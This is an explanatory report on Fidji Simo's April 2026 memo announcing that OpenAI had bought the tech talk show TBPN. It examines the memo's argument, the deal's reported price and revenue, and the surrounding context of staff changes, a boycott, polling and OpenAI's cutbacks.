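# Fidji Simo's message to OpenAI staff on the purchase of TBPN

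## What is the note, and whom does it concern?

On 2 April 2026 Fidji Simo, then one of the most senior executives at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote to staff that the company had bought TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), a daily live talk show about technology and business. Her reason was that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us". She wrote that OpenAI was driving a large technological change and so had a responsibility to help people talk about it constructively. She promised that the show's makers would keep choosing their own guests and topics, and said she also wanted their help with OpenAI's marketing.

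OpenAI (2026) published the note on its website the same day Simo sent it to staff, under the headline "OpenAI acquires TBPN" and a line saying she had shared it "earlier today". Below the note, the page had a statement from Jordi Hays, one of the show's two hosts, and a short description of the programme. The memo was therefore also the public announcement, and reporters quoted it as both. It is best read as a public statement addressed to employees, and it is weak evidence of what Simo might have told colleagues in confidence.

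According to The Information, a technology news site, some OpenAI employees took the news for a belated April Fools' joke. The hosts played on the same idea on air that Thursday. In Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), NPR's Shannon Bond reports that Hays said the next April Fools' Day was 364 days off, and that his co-host, John Coogan, read out the headline from OpenAI's blog and assured viewers that it was real.

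IBTimes UK slightly changed Simo's best-known phrase in the headline of *OpenAI Buys TBPN*, which has her claiming that the "Standard PR Playbook" does not apply. Simo, who did not define the playbook, used the word "communications", which is broader than public relations and can include marketing and a company's dealings with its own staff.

In the note, Simo referred to OpenAI's mission, "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, though researchers and companies set the threshold differently. Simo based part of her case for buying the talk show on this idea, and by then the term was also in her job title.

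### Simo and her two titles

Simo headed the Facebook app at Meta, then ran Instacart, a grocery delivery company, and joined OpenAI's board in March 2024, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Executive Fidji Simo Steps Down For Health Reasons*. In May 2025 OpenAI hired her as CEO of Applications. Kahn (2025), writing in Fortune, reported that she would lead a new Applications division containing all the company's products and business operations, and would answer directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

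Most reports of the TBPN purchase still used that title, including Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*, although it was about a week out of date. The Information described her as "now CEO of AGI Deployment", and the day after the note, Axios called her head of AGI deployment in *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). OpenAI's post gave her name without a title.

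The change was part of a reorganisation that Altman announced to staff on Tuesday 24 March, nine days before the note, according to The Information. Heath (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, a newsletter dated 25 March, wrote that Simo was now CEO of "AGI Deployment", which he described as "essentially everything else" once Altman had moved safety and security under other executives. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* adds that Simo's whole product organisation took the new name. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026) later linked the new title to a shift in the company's focus towards AGI and robotics research and a single "super-app" combining more of its products.

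Simo signed the note as CEO of AGI Deployment, though many readers knew her by her earlier title, CEO of Applications. She ran products and business, not the research meant to produce AGI. Shontell (2026), in *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions*, notes that Simo had also been overseeing the communications department and had championed the purchase internally. The Information credits her with spearheading the deal. The note is therefore an account of the purchase by someone who had pushed for it. She had little time to carry out the project, because she announced a medical leave the next day and gave up the post in July.

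### A talk show for people in technology

Coogan and Hays started the programme in October 2024 as the Technology Brothers Podcast, a weekly recording made at first in a dark room at a private club in downtown Los Angeles. TBPN's president, Dylan Abruscato, described how it developed in an interview with the Television Academy, the organisation behind the Emmy awards (*Why Top Tech Titans Talk to TBPN*, 2026). The hosts went from one episode a week to three and then five, but technology news moved so fast that episodes felt stale by the time they were online, so they began broadcasting live and later added guests. In March 2025 they took the name TBPN and settled into the present format, three hours every weekday from a studio in Hollywood, starting at 11 a.m. Pacific time.

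In the first hour of a typical episode, Coogan and Hays react to the day's news and to what people in the industry are posting online. The second hour usually features one or two prominent guests, and the third is a series of short interviews, many of them with founders who have just raised money or launched a product. The show looks like a sports channel, with tickers, on-screen graphics and a giant gong that the hosts bang to celebrate a funding round. When AI companies were bidding for researchers in the summer of 2025, TBPN covered the moves like player transfers and made trading cards for them. The New York Times, as quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*, called it "SportsCenter for the terminally online M.B.A. grad", a reference to ESPN's sports news programme.

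Neither host comes from journalism. Coogan co-founded Soylent, which sells meal-replacement drinks, and Lucy, a nicotine brand. Hays co-founded Party Round, a tool that start-ups used to raise money. According to a Fast Company passage quoted in *What's behind the TBPN tech biz talk show* (Roush, 2026), early on they printed out posts from X and read them aloud, expecting the people who wrote them to share the clips.

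TBPN's tone is friendly, and the industry likes that. *OpenAI has acquired TBPN tech news show* (Roush, 2026) quotes Katie Deighton of the Wall Street Journal, who reported that powerful people in Silicon Valley consider the show more supportive than traditional news outlets. Elizabeth Spiers, a media strategist who co-founded the website Gawker, told NPR that the hosts generally believe most of what happens in Silicon Valley is good for society, and that their coverage reflects this. The hosts do not claim to be reporters. Abruscato told the Television Academy that publicists offer TBPN exclusive news dozens of times a day, and that the team sends them to the Journal, Bloomberg or the Financial Times, then invites the same people on to discuss the story once it is out. Coogan responds to the charge of softness by saying that his hardest questions are technical, about whether an engineering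 decision or a business strategy makes sense. All this fits a trade programme, and it also means that TBPN depended on other people's reporting for most of its facts before OpenAI owned it.

The show's great strength has been its access to prominent guests. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Alex Karp of Palantir and the investor Marc Andreessen have all appeared, and Altman has appeared several times. The company behind the show was very small. The Journal put its staff at eleven in April 2026, although Abruscato's interviewer counted ten in June.

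Altman knew Coogan before TBPN existed. He invested in Soylent, Coogan's first company, and Axios reported that Coogan told viewers on the day of the announcement that the two had known each other for about 13 years. Altman also called TBPN his favourite tech show. His investment in Soylent gave him no share in the sale of TBPN, which had no outside investors.

### How many people watch

TBPN's audience is small by television standards. Nearly every report puts it at about 70,000 viewers an episode across all platforms. The Journal printed that figure on 2 April 2026, and Abruscato repeated it two months later, specifying unique viewers. If both are right, the daily audience had not visibly grown after two months of publicity under a rich new owner, but Abruscato's number may have been old, since he qualified it with "last we checked".

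Subscriber counts measure how many people have chosen to follow the programme on a platform. Net Influencer, a trade publication, reported 58,000 YouTube subscribers at the time of the deal. About a week later, on 8 April, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public gave 74,000, along with about 345,000 followers on X. The difference of 16,000 YouTube subscribers is probably due to curiosity about the purchase.

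TBPN's value to OpenAI lay in who was watching. Abruscato describes the audience as founders, investors and early employees of start-ups, and NPR's account adds executives. Simo wrote of the team's "proven ability to convene influential voices". The purchase added little reach, since ChatGPT has vastly more users in any hour than TBPN has viewers in a day.

### What OpenAI paid, and for what

OpenAI and TBPN did not disclose the price. The only sourced figure comes from the Financial Times, which cited one person with knowledge of the terms for a deal in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Elektrine, a discussion site, carries the article's opening lines. The Television Academy later mentioned "a reported $100-125 million", but this figure deserves less weight because the Academy didn't say who had reported it. It would be at the bottom of the Financial Times' range.

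Other terms are better established. TBPN joined OpenAI's Strategy organisation, where it reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Its staff would continue making the show and also work on OpenAI's communications and marketing. The Journal reported that TBPN would wind down its advertising business, its source of income. The Next Web (2026) listed sponsors including the fintech companies Ramp and Plaid, the New York Stock Exchange, and Google's Gemini, an AI model that competes with OpenAI's.

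Reports of TBPN's revenue seem to contradict each other. They agree on 2025, when the company took about $5 million from advertising. For 2026, Axios gave $15 million and most others gave $30 million or more. The two figures have different origins:

- The $15 million was a sales target. It goes back to a Journal article of September 2025, quoted by Roush (2025), in *Daily tech video podcast TBPN hires president*. TBPN had just hired Abruscato and charged him with tripling advertising revenue in 2026. Axios repeated the target in April without its date.
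- The $30 million was a forecast. On 2 April 2026 the Journal, as Roush quotes it, passed on TBPN's own expectation that it would take more than $30 million that year. This covers revenue of every kind.

The difference in what they measure cannot explain the doubling. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Media Expansion* cites the Financial Times as saying that most of the $30 million would come from advertising, so advertising alone must have been running ahead of the old target. More likely, sales went well over the winter. Hays said in December 2025 that TBPN had nearly sold out its 2026 advertising space through year-long sponsorships, according to Net Influencer, which counted more than 25 advertisers. Still, the Journal got both the target and the forecast from TBPN, and a company in talks to sell has good reason to give an optimistic forecast.

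If "low hundreds of millions" means somewhere between $100 million and $300 million, the price works out at these multiples of revenue:

| Assumed price | 2025 advertising revenue (about $5 million) | 2026 advertising target ($15 million) | 2026 revenue forecast ($30 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20 times | 7 times | 3 times |
| $200 million | 40 times | 13 times | 7 times |
| $300 million | 60 times | 20 times | 10 times |

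The choice of year affects the ratio of price to revenue more than the uncertainty about the price does. OpenAI paid a very high multiple of what TBPN had actually earned, which is how Shontell saw it, but the price looks much less strange against the forecast for a company growing sixfold in a year. Neither ratio describes the deal well, because OpenAI did not intend to keep the revenue. The $30 million is closer to a further cost, the income that TBPN would give up by dropping its advertisers. OpenAI could easily afford it, having announced a $122 billion funding round in the same week, of which even $300 million is about a quarter of one per cent.

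A buyer that discards the revenue must want something else, in this case what marketers call owned media. These are the channels that a company controls itself, such as its website, its newsletter or a programme it pays for. Earned media is coverage by independent outlets, and paid media is advertising. Before April 2026, an interview with Altman on TBPN was earned media for OpenAI, while Google's sponsorship of the show for Gemini was paid media. The purchase made TBPN owned media for OpenAI, regardless of how much freedom the hosts kept over its content. Axios saw a practical risk that executives at rival companies might stop coming and that the show could fill up with OpenAI's partners and investors.

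## What does the note say, step by step?

Simo's message is about 340 words long, in six short paragraphs. OpenAI put a subheading above it, "Accelerating the global conversation around AI". Field (2026) attributed that line to the memo in *OpenAI just bought TBPN*, a report for The Verge, but it is not part of Simo's text, and she wrote nothing about speed.

Simo begins by announcing the purchase and says she is excited about it, a word she uses three times. She writes that TBPN's team has good editorial instincts, understands its audience and can attract influential people. She praises the show as one of the places where the conversation about AI and "builders" (industry slang for people who start companies and make products) is "actually happening day to day". She adds that many of her colleagues already watch it and rely on it to keep up.

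Simo's remark about the playbook comes in the third paragraph. She presents it as a conclusion she reached while thinking about how OpenAI should communicate in future. Communications had become part of her job because, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had been without a chief communications officer since Hannah Wong left earlier in the year. Simo then writes that OpenAI isn't a typical company, that it is driving "a really big technological shift", and that its mission obliges it to make room for "a real, constructive conversation" about what AI is changing. She wants builders and people who use the technology to be at the centre of it.

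Simo says TBPN has built exactly this, so it made more sense to bring the team in and help it "scale" than to try to recreate the show. She promises that TBPN will keep running its programming, choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions. She calls this freedom "foundational to their credibility" and says the agreement explicitly protects it.

In the fifth paragraph, Simo turns to marketing. She says the TBPN team has helped many brands market themselves online and that its ideas have impressed her. She wants to use its talent "outside of the show" on how OpenAI brings AI to the world. She ends by placing TBPN in the Strategy organisation under Chris Lehane and welcoming the newcomers by their first names. She doesn't give Lehane's title, which staff would have known, and news reports differed on it. Axios called him chief global affairs officer, Field called him vice-president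 of global policy, and The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* called him head of communications. The Decoder's description suggests that the show joined the press office, but Simo placed it in Strategy.

### The statement from Jordi Hays

OpenAI printed three sentences from Hays beneath the note as "a statement from TBPN". He says the show had "a front-row seat" to OpenAI and the whole industry for a year. The hosts had sometimes criticised the industry, he says, but when they got to know "Sam" and his team, they were struck most by their "openness to feedback and commitment to getting this right". He ends by saying it matters a lot to them to move "from commentary to real impact" in how the technology is distributed and understood around the world.

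Hays does not mention editorial independence here. His last sentence fits better with Simo's paragraph on marketing, since a commentator who wants to influence how a technology is distributed is taking on work beyond commentary. Field quotes him as telling his followers on X that day that "TBPN will stay the same", but with a lot more resources. The two statements give different impressions of the deal, but both can be true if the show continues and the team also does other work, as Simo describes.

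The two companies evidently shared some text. Tubefilter's *TBPN makes millions by covering Silicon Valley like 'SportsCenter'* reports that Hays's statement was attached to TBPN's own announcement on Substack, a newsletter platform. Axios reports that Coogan told viewers on air that "a core part of this is editorial independence", which is Simo's sentence word for word. He may have been reading from her note, since he had read out its headline. He then went further than Simo, saying that because the show is live "we don't need to run anything through anyone".

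OpenAI ended the page with a paragraph about TBPN that quotes the New York Times calling it "Silicon Valley's newest obsession". OpenAI did not quote the word "boosterish", which the Times also used to describe the hosts' commentary in its October 2025 profile, according to Variety's *OpenAI Buys TBPN, a Daily Tech Talk Show*.

### The argument in seven steps

Simo was writing a cheerful announcement, and she did not lay out her reasoning as an argument. She puts her conclusion about the playbook before the reasons for it, and leaves readers to work out how the sentences connect. In logical order, her case goes like this:

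1. OpenAI is not a typical company, because it is driving a very large technological shift.
2. The standard communications playbook therefore does not apply to it.
3. OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, brings a responsibility to help create a space for constructive conversation about the changes AI creates, with builders and users at the centre.
4. TBPN is already such a space.
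5. Buying TBPN and supporting it therefore makes more sense than building a copy.
6. TBPN's credibility rests on its editorial independence, which the agreement protects.
7. Separately, TBPN's team is good at communications and marketing, and will do some of that work for OpenAI.

Simo uses "so" only once in the message, when she moves from TBPN's merits to the decision to buy it. She uses "and" to join the claim that the usual communications playbook doesn't suit OpenAI to the claim that OpenAI has a responsibility to encourage public conversation. Neither claim implies the other, since a company could accept that responsibility and keep an ordinary press office, or give up ordinary communications without feeling any such responsibility. To justify buying a talk show, Simo needs both claims, along with what she says about TBPN.

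### What Simo leaves the reader to supply

Simo does not say what the standard playbook includes. If she means press releases, prepared quotations and interviews, her own message became a fair example of it once OpenAI added a supportive statement from the seller and a paragraph of company background. *Kirkland Advises OpenAI on Acquisition of TBPN* (2026), from Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that worked on the deal, links to the page as "OpenAI's press release" and repeats its description of the team almost word for word. If the playbook also includes buying media, the purchase itself follows it. Axios reports that Plaid, a TBPN sponsor, had bought the publication This Week in Fintech only a month earlier. Simo probably meant something narrower, such as relying on other people's outlets to explain the company, but this is a guess.

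She also does not say why the playbook fails. Being unusual doesn't fully explain it, because an unusual company can still send out press releases. She might think that product announcements can't adequately explain a change this large, or that journalists do not give OpenAI a fair hearing, though she writes nothing against the press. A programme for the general public would better address the need for explanation, while a company tired of hostile questions would want a friendly programme. TBPN has a small audience of industry insiders, so it suits the second purpose better.

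The largest gap in the note's argument is between OpenAI's responsibility to contribute to a constructive conversation and its purchase of TBPN. Simo compares buying TBPN with only one alternative, building something like it. OpenAI could also have sponsored the show, as Google did for Gemini, or kept sending guests such as Altman, who last appeared in February. It could have answered its critics on their own programmes. Each would have contributed to the conversation without giving one participant ownership of the show.

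When Semafor asked him about the sale, Lehane argued that people need an alternative place for such conversations, and that it will be more effective "the more independent" it is and the more people recognise this. That is a good reason to leave the hosts alone after buying the show, but a poor reason to buy it, since TBPN was more independent before the sale. Lehane also cited the resurgence of X under Elon Musk as an example of what can happen when a big company owns a media property. Semafor's reporter thought the advantage of Musk's ownership "debatable at best".

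Simo's paragraph on marketing partly explains why OpenAI bought the show. An owner can put the hosts to work on its own campaigns, which a sponsor or a guest cannot do. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires tech industry podcast company TBPN* (2026) suggested that the team's marketing knowledge may have been the main reason for the deal, given how little revenue TBPN had, and noted that Hays once founded an advertising network that matched brands with YouTube personalities. Fortune raised the possibility of an "acqui-hire", the purchase of a company chiefly to get its staff. Simo puts the conversation first and introduces the marketing work with "also", but she gives marketing 80 words and editorial independence 40. PPC Land, a trade site for advertisers, treats the two as separate rationales and sees a tension between them that depends on how the independence terms work in practice.

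### The wording and the headlines

In its headline, IBTimes UK replaced "communications" with "PR" and added "to AGI" at the end, which changes what the sentence is about. Simo wrote that the playbook doesn't apply "to us", meaning OpenAI, and IBTimes UK quotes her correctly further down. AGI comes up three sentences later in her message, as the reason the company has a responsibility to encourage conversation. Her reason for rejecting the playbook doesn't depend on AGI. It rests on the "technological shift" that OpenAI is driving, and the AI products already on sale in April 2026 might well count as one. A reader who knows only the headline would think Simo had made a claim about a future technology.

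Other outlets' headlines emphasized different parts of the story. Variety focused on "constructive conversation", which fairly reflects the note. The Decoder was interpreting Simo's motives when it wrote that OpenAI had decided to fight critical coverage of AI by owning "a newsroom". She mentions neither critical coverage nor a newsroom, and TBPN had little that resembled one.

Reporters also quoted two versions of the sentence about OpenAI's mission. On OpenAI's website, Simo refers to "our mission to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", but Variety, Field and IBTimes UK quote her as writing "the mission of bringing AGI to the world". OpenAI probably changed the page within hours. Variety and Field both quote other phrases that come from the web page and not from Simo's message, so they were probably working from an early version or advance copy of the page.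 A SiliconANGLE story stamped 18:38 Eastern time that evening already had the present wording. OpenAI's page has no correction notice. Staff and the public may also have received different texts.

The change affects the argument slightly. In the wording that Variety printed, OpenAI's task is to deliver AGI, and its responsibility comes from making a product that will disrupt other people's lives. In the present wording, the task is to make sure that everyone benefits, so talking with the public looks more like part of the mission. The present wording is also closer to OpenAI's long-stated mission, which would be reason enough to correct the earlier one.

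The phrase "Editorial Independence Covenant" comes from TBPN's Substack post, according to Tubefilter, not from Simo. The word "covenant" appears nowhere on OpenAI's page. Om Malik, a technology writer and investor, made fun of the phrase on his website and added, in *Why OpenAI bought TBPN*, that when "a press release mentions editorial independence four times" readers know where things are going. Simo's note uses the phrase "editorial independence" once and the word "editorial" three times, counting "editorial instincts" and "editorial decisions". Malik may have been counting mentions in TBPN's announcement, or he may have counted each of the freedoms Simo lists as a separate mention, which would bring the total to four. His suspicion of the promise does not depend on the number, but the number is not a reliable count for Simo's note.

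Tubefilter also quotes Simo calling the show a "real-time window into what's happening in AI", but that quotation is not in the note either. She evidently made another statement about the deal, and some coverage mixes the two.

### Who takes part in the conversation

Simo names builders and people using the technology as central to the conversation she wants. The second group is large, since ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of users. Many of them dislike or fear AI, but she includes them only as users. She does not mention critics of the industry, the officials who regulate it, or people whom AI affects whether or not they use it, such as a translator who loses work to it or a family living beside a new data centre. A short staff message need not list everyone, and putting some people at the centre does not exclude the rest, but her sentence narrows from "all of humanity" to the product's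 makers and customers.

The users are hard to find on TBPN. Its guests are mostly founders, investors and executives, and so is much of its audience. Simo's claim that TBPN has built "exactly" the space she described is true for the builders but doubtful for everyone else. Her paragraph on marketing does mention people in general, but only as an audience that OpenAI helps to "understand the full impact of this technology on their daily lives". She doesn't say what OpenAI might learn from them.

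### What Simo left out

Several facts that reporters put near the top of their stories are missing from her message:

- **The price.** Neither company disclosed it.
- **Advertising.** Simo says nothing about TBPN's sponsors or the end of its advertising business.
- **Public distrust.** An NBC News poll in March, which Michigan Public cites, found that most American voters think AI's risks outweigh its benefits. The only credibility Simo mentions is TBPN's.
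- **The expected share offering.** PPC Land, citing Reuters, says OpenAI was aiming to sell shares to the public in the fourth quarter of 2026.
- **The risks of AI.** Simo refers to "the changes AI creates" and the technology's "full impact", which can cover harm as well as benefit. She does not mention safety, jobs or any particular danger.

How OpenAI publishes such messages explains part of this. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) used the same format to announce that Simo was joining, with a message from Altman under the line "Sam shared this message with the company earlier today". Altman told staff then that a leak had forced him to announce the news earlier than planned. An OpenAI executive writing to employees in 2026 would have known that the public would read the message too.

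Anything Simo told staff about the price would therefore have become public. American securities law also limits what a company may say about its shares before it offers them, so her silence on the offering is unsurprising. Admitting that OpenAI was buying a popular show because people distrusted the company would have damaged the show on its first day under OpenAI. Publication does less to explain why she left out the risks of AI, since OpenAI often discusses them in public. More likely, she thought they didn't belong in a short message welcoming new colleagues. The Wall Street Journal reported the end of the advertising business the same day, so that was no great secret.

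PPC Land remarks that Simo stated the communications purpose of the purchase more directly than companies usually do in such announcements. A press officer might have hidden that purpose, but Simo was writing to staff, which may explain her openness. Her marketing colleagues had to know that the talk show's hosts would soon join in their work, and she told them so in the same message that promised the hosts independence.

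Simo does not say in her note why a daily talk show was not a "side quest," though employees were especially likely to ask. A few weeks earlier, executives had told them to cut back on side quests and concentrate on products for businesses. In *Why OpenAI's Fidji Simo Bought the TBPN Podcast*, in The Information, Palazzolo describes Simo as the executive who was trying to stamp out such distractions.

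## Why did OpenAI want to communicate differently in early 2026?

Simo's reason for abandoning the usual playbook was that OpenAI isn't a typical company. This does not explain why she wanted a change in April 2026, because OpenAI had been just as unusual a year earlier. Its circumstances had changed since then, but she mentions none of the events of the preceding months in her note.

### A vacant post

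Hannah Wong, OpenAI's first chief communications officer, had joined from Apple in 2021 and built up the department. In December 2025 she decided to leave at the end of January, according to Axios' *OpenAI comms chief Hannah Wong to depart the company* (2025). OpenAI temporarily put Lindsey Held Bolton, a vice-president, in charge of the team, reporting to the chief marketing officer, Kate Rouch, and planned a formal search for a successor.

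The post was still vacant on 4 April, according to Shontell. Rouch presumably reported to Simo, which would have put communications under marketing and both under Simo. That may be why she refers to "comms and marketing" in the note as if they were one job.

The vacancy gave Simo a practical reason to think about how OpenAI should communicate, and buying TBPN brought in people with some of the right skills. But it was an odd way to replace Wong, whose job had included press relations, staff announcements and events. Neither Coogan nor Hays had done anything like running a press office for a company of OpenAI's size.

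### Donations, a military contract and a boycott

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was already worried about AI's unpopularity and spending his own money on the problem. In 2025 he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump, and $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes candidates it considers hostile to AI. Attack of the Fanboy reports that they pledged another $25 million to Leading the Future for 2026, and that Brockman's largest earlier donation was $5,400, to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016. He discussed the gifts with Wired in February 2026. According to Gizmodo's summary of his explanation, he wants to encourage the government to support AI while the technology is getting bad press.

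Political donations also turned some people against OpenAI. They were the first grievance of QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to stop using ChatGPT, according to Barrientos in *Anthropic’s Claude Hits #1 as ChatGPT Boycott Claims First Major Tech Scalp*. The campaign was little more than scattered complaints until the end of February.

That month Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, fell out with the US Defense Department after refusing to remove safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to TechRadar's *‘Find a way to work together’*. On Friday 27 February Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might reach its own agreement with the department, and a few hours later he announced the agreement on X, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had taken Anthropic's place in a deal worth up to $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic’s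 Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026).

The next day, a Saturday, Americans deleted ChatGPT's mobile app 295% more often than on Friday, according to Sensor Tower, a company that tracks apps. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) gives the usual daily change as 9%. It also reports that ChatGPT's US downloads fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, while Claude's rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday. Claude became the most popular iPhone app that weekend and led on all phones in the United States by Monday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which also reports that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store grew by 775%.

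These figures measure day-to-day changes and don't show how many people left. Deletions can quadruple and still involve a small share of an app's hundreds of millions of users. Barrientos writes that ChatGPT's market share fell from 69.1% to 45.3% after the exodus, but the drop in downloads that weekend was far too small to cause that in a few days, so he is probably describing a much longer decline. OpenAI clearly lost customers and goodwill over the contract, but it is unclear how many customers it lost.

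By Monday night Altman had conceded that the rushed deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026). He said OpenAI was working with the department on additions to the agreement to ensure that nobody used its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans and that agencies such as the National Security Agency could not rely on its services. His words suggest a presentation problem, but OpenAI was also changing the contract. Critics would have objected to the original terms even if OpenAI had announced the deal more carefully.

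### What Americans thought of AI

That same weekend, NBC News (2026) was polling 1,000 registered voters. The survey ran from 27 February to 3 March and had a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. NBC News asked voters whether, in general, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks or the reverse, and varied the order of the two answers. 57% said the risks outweigh the benefits, and 34% said the benefits outweigh the risks. Another 7% weren't sure, and 2% volunteered that it was a little of both.

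In the same poll, 26% of voters had positive feelings about AI and 46% had negative ones. This 20-point gap was slightly worse than the one for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. More voters disliked ICE than disliked AI, but many more also liked it. Of those polled, 56% had used ChatGPT or a similar product in the past two or three months, so at least 13% of voters must have both used AI and thought its risks greater than its benefits.

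The poll is weaker evidence about OpenAI because NBC News asked about AI in general. The interviews also began on the day Altman announced the military contract, and NBC News published no earlier results for the question about risks and benefits. The effect of the boycott on the answers therefore cannot be measured.

A Quinnipiac poll shows the trend better. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported on 30 March, three days before the note, that 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. It gave the increase since the previous April as 11%, evidently meaning percentage points.

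Altman also said that he had misjudged public distrust. Speaking about work with the government, he told the journalist Laurie Segall, in an interview quoted by TechRadar: "the intensity of the current mood of mistrust, I was miscalibrated on". He acknowledged that many people "really don't trust the government to follow the law". He had underestimated how people would feel about an AI company helping the state, which has more to do with the military contract than with AI's general reputation. NPR's report, carried by Michigan Public, gave the remark a broader meaning, saying that he had misjudged the level of distrust towards AI. NPR called the remark recent on 8 April, so he may have made it just before or just after the purchase.

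### Money, shares and a lawsuit

On 31 March, two days before the note, OpenAI announced a $122 billion funding round that valued the company at $852 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). But $35 billion of Amazon's money, more than a quarter of the round, depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone.

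The share offering that OpenAI hoped to make later in the year is a more plausible reason for buying TBPN than the funding round. A company about to sell shares to the public has to care what investors think of it, and TBPN's audience includes many of them. The funding round is unlikely to have been a reason because the three big investors had already backed a $110 billion fundraising in February, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Turns to Wachtell for Latest Fundraising Round* (2026). Their combined contribution to the final round was the same amount.

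OpenAI also faced a trial that spring. Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and now runs a competitor, had sued it for abandoning its original non-profit purpose. The case was certain to bring unfriendly coverage of Altman and Brockman, whatever the verdict. A friendly daily programme might have been useful, but there is no evidence that OpenAI bought TBPN with the trial in mind.

### How the deal came about

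Gold and Stelter reported for CNN, in *OpenAI isn’t just buying a podcast*, that OpenAI approached TBPN earlier in 2026 and that Simo led the effort. They did not say in which month. If OpenAI approached the hosts in January or early February, the boycott cannot have given it the idea, though it may have made executives keener to finish the deal. If the approach came in March, the boycott is a much more plausible cause. The Information reported that the deal followed "a series of public relations stumbles" in recent months, but this does not show that the stumbles led to it.

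Altman had known Coogan for years and called TBPN his favourite tech show, so OpenAI had reason to notice it even without a crisis. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology and politics at the University of Washington, told NPR that the company seemed to be buying a niche publication partly "because we like it and we can". She also thought it was trying to control the conversation among technology insiders. Her first explanation implies less careful planning by OpenAI than most others do, and it fits what reporters have established about Altman and Coogan. However, O'Mara was judging from outside the company.

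### The "side quests" message

At an all-hands meeting in the week of 9 March, Simo told staff that Altman and other leaders were looking for areas to cut back so that OpenAI could concentrate on coding and business users, according to Arámburo (2026), in *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*, a Reuters summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The date is inferred from Peers, in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus*. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," Simo said, as quoted in Futurism's *Code Crimson*. In video games, a side quest is an optional task that takes the player away from the main story.

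The largest cut came on 24 March, when OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, six months after launching it as a separate app. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gave up a partnership in which Disney would have licensed its characters for Sora and taken a $1 billion stake in the company. The Information reports that OpenAI had also scaled back Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT feature that Simo had doubts about, and shelved plans to let the chatbot write erotica. Simo announced the purchase of TBPN, a talk show, nine days after the Sora announcement.

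CNN asked Lehane whether TBPN was a new side quest. He replied that OpenAI was focused on where it allocates its compute, the processing power that AI systems use, and that TBPN "has nothing to do with compute". This is true, and it distinguishes the show from Sora, which had used a lot of scarce computing power. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* quotes a statement in which OpenAI's spokesperson gave growing demand for compute as part of the reason for closing the app.

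But Lehane's reply answers only part of the objection, because the same spokesperson also mentioned focus, and Simo's complaint in March was about distraction. Executives' attention is limited, as computing power is. The purchase had already taken up some of Simo's time, and TBPN would now report to Lehane. OpenAI had also cut back Instant Checkout, though a shopping feature probably needs far less computing power than a video generator, which suggests that computing power was not the only concern.

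He could have given the better answer that every large company has to communicate, and that OpenAI, with no permanent head of communications, practically had to hire people who were good at it. The show also suits the new strategy. Lehane told Gold and Stelter that TBPN's core audience is developers, builders and entrepreneurs, and these are the people most likely to buy coding tools and business software. This defence works better for the team's marketing than for the daily show.

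Simo very likely knew about the deal when she spoke to staff. OpenAI had approached TBPN earlier in the year, and she announced the purchase less than four weeks after the meeting. If she did know, either she did not consider the purchase a side quest or she made an exception for a project of her own.

### What OpenAI gave as its motives

After the deal, Altman told Axios co-founder Mike Allen that he wanted TBPN because AI needs better marketing and storytelling. He described AI as one of the least popular technologies despite its potential, according to TelecomLive's *AI needs ‘better marketing’, says Sam Altman after buying media platform TBPN*. TelecomLive gets the show's full name wrong, but its account agrees with TheWrap's *Sam Altman Calls TBPN Hosts ‘Genius Marketers,’ Vows Editorial Independence*, which takes its headline from the same interview. Lehane told CNN that the team's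 skills would help as OpenAI built "our own franchises and our own channels", so he expected the company to do more of this kind of work. He told Semafor that much of the purpose was to give the hosts the resources to reach more people (*OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem*, 2026).

These statements are fairly credible, even though executives often revise their reasons afterwards, because talking about marketing made it harder for OpenAI's leaders to defend their promise that TBPN would stay independent. AI's unpopularity and the wish for better marketing are therefore documented motives. Wong's departure is a documented circumstance that made the purchase more useful, and Shontell's suggestion that the hosts might fill the gap is a reasonable inference from it. Reporters have established no link beyond timing between the purchase and the boycott, the share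 offering or Musk's lawsuit.

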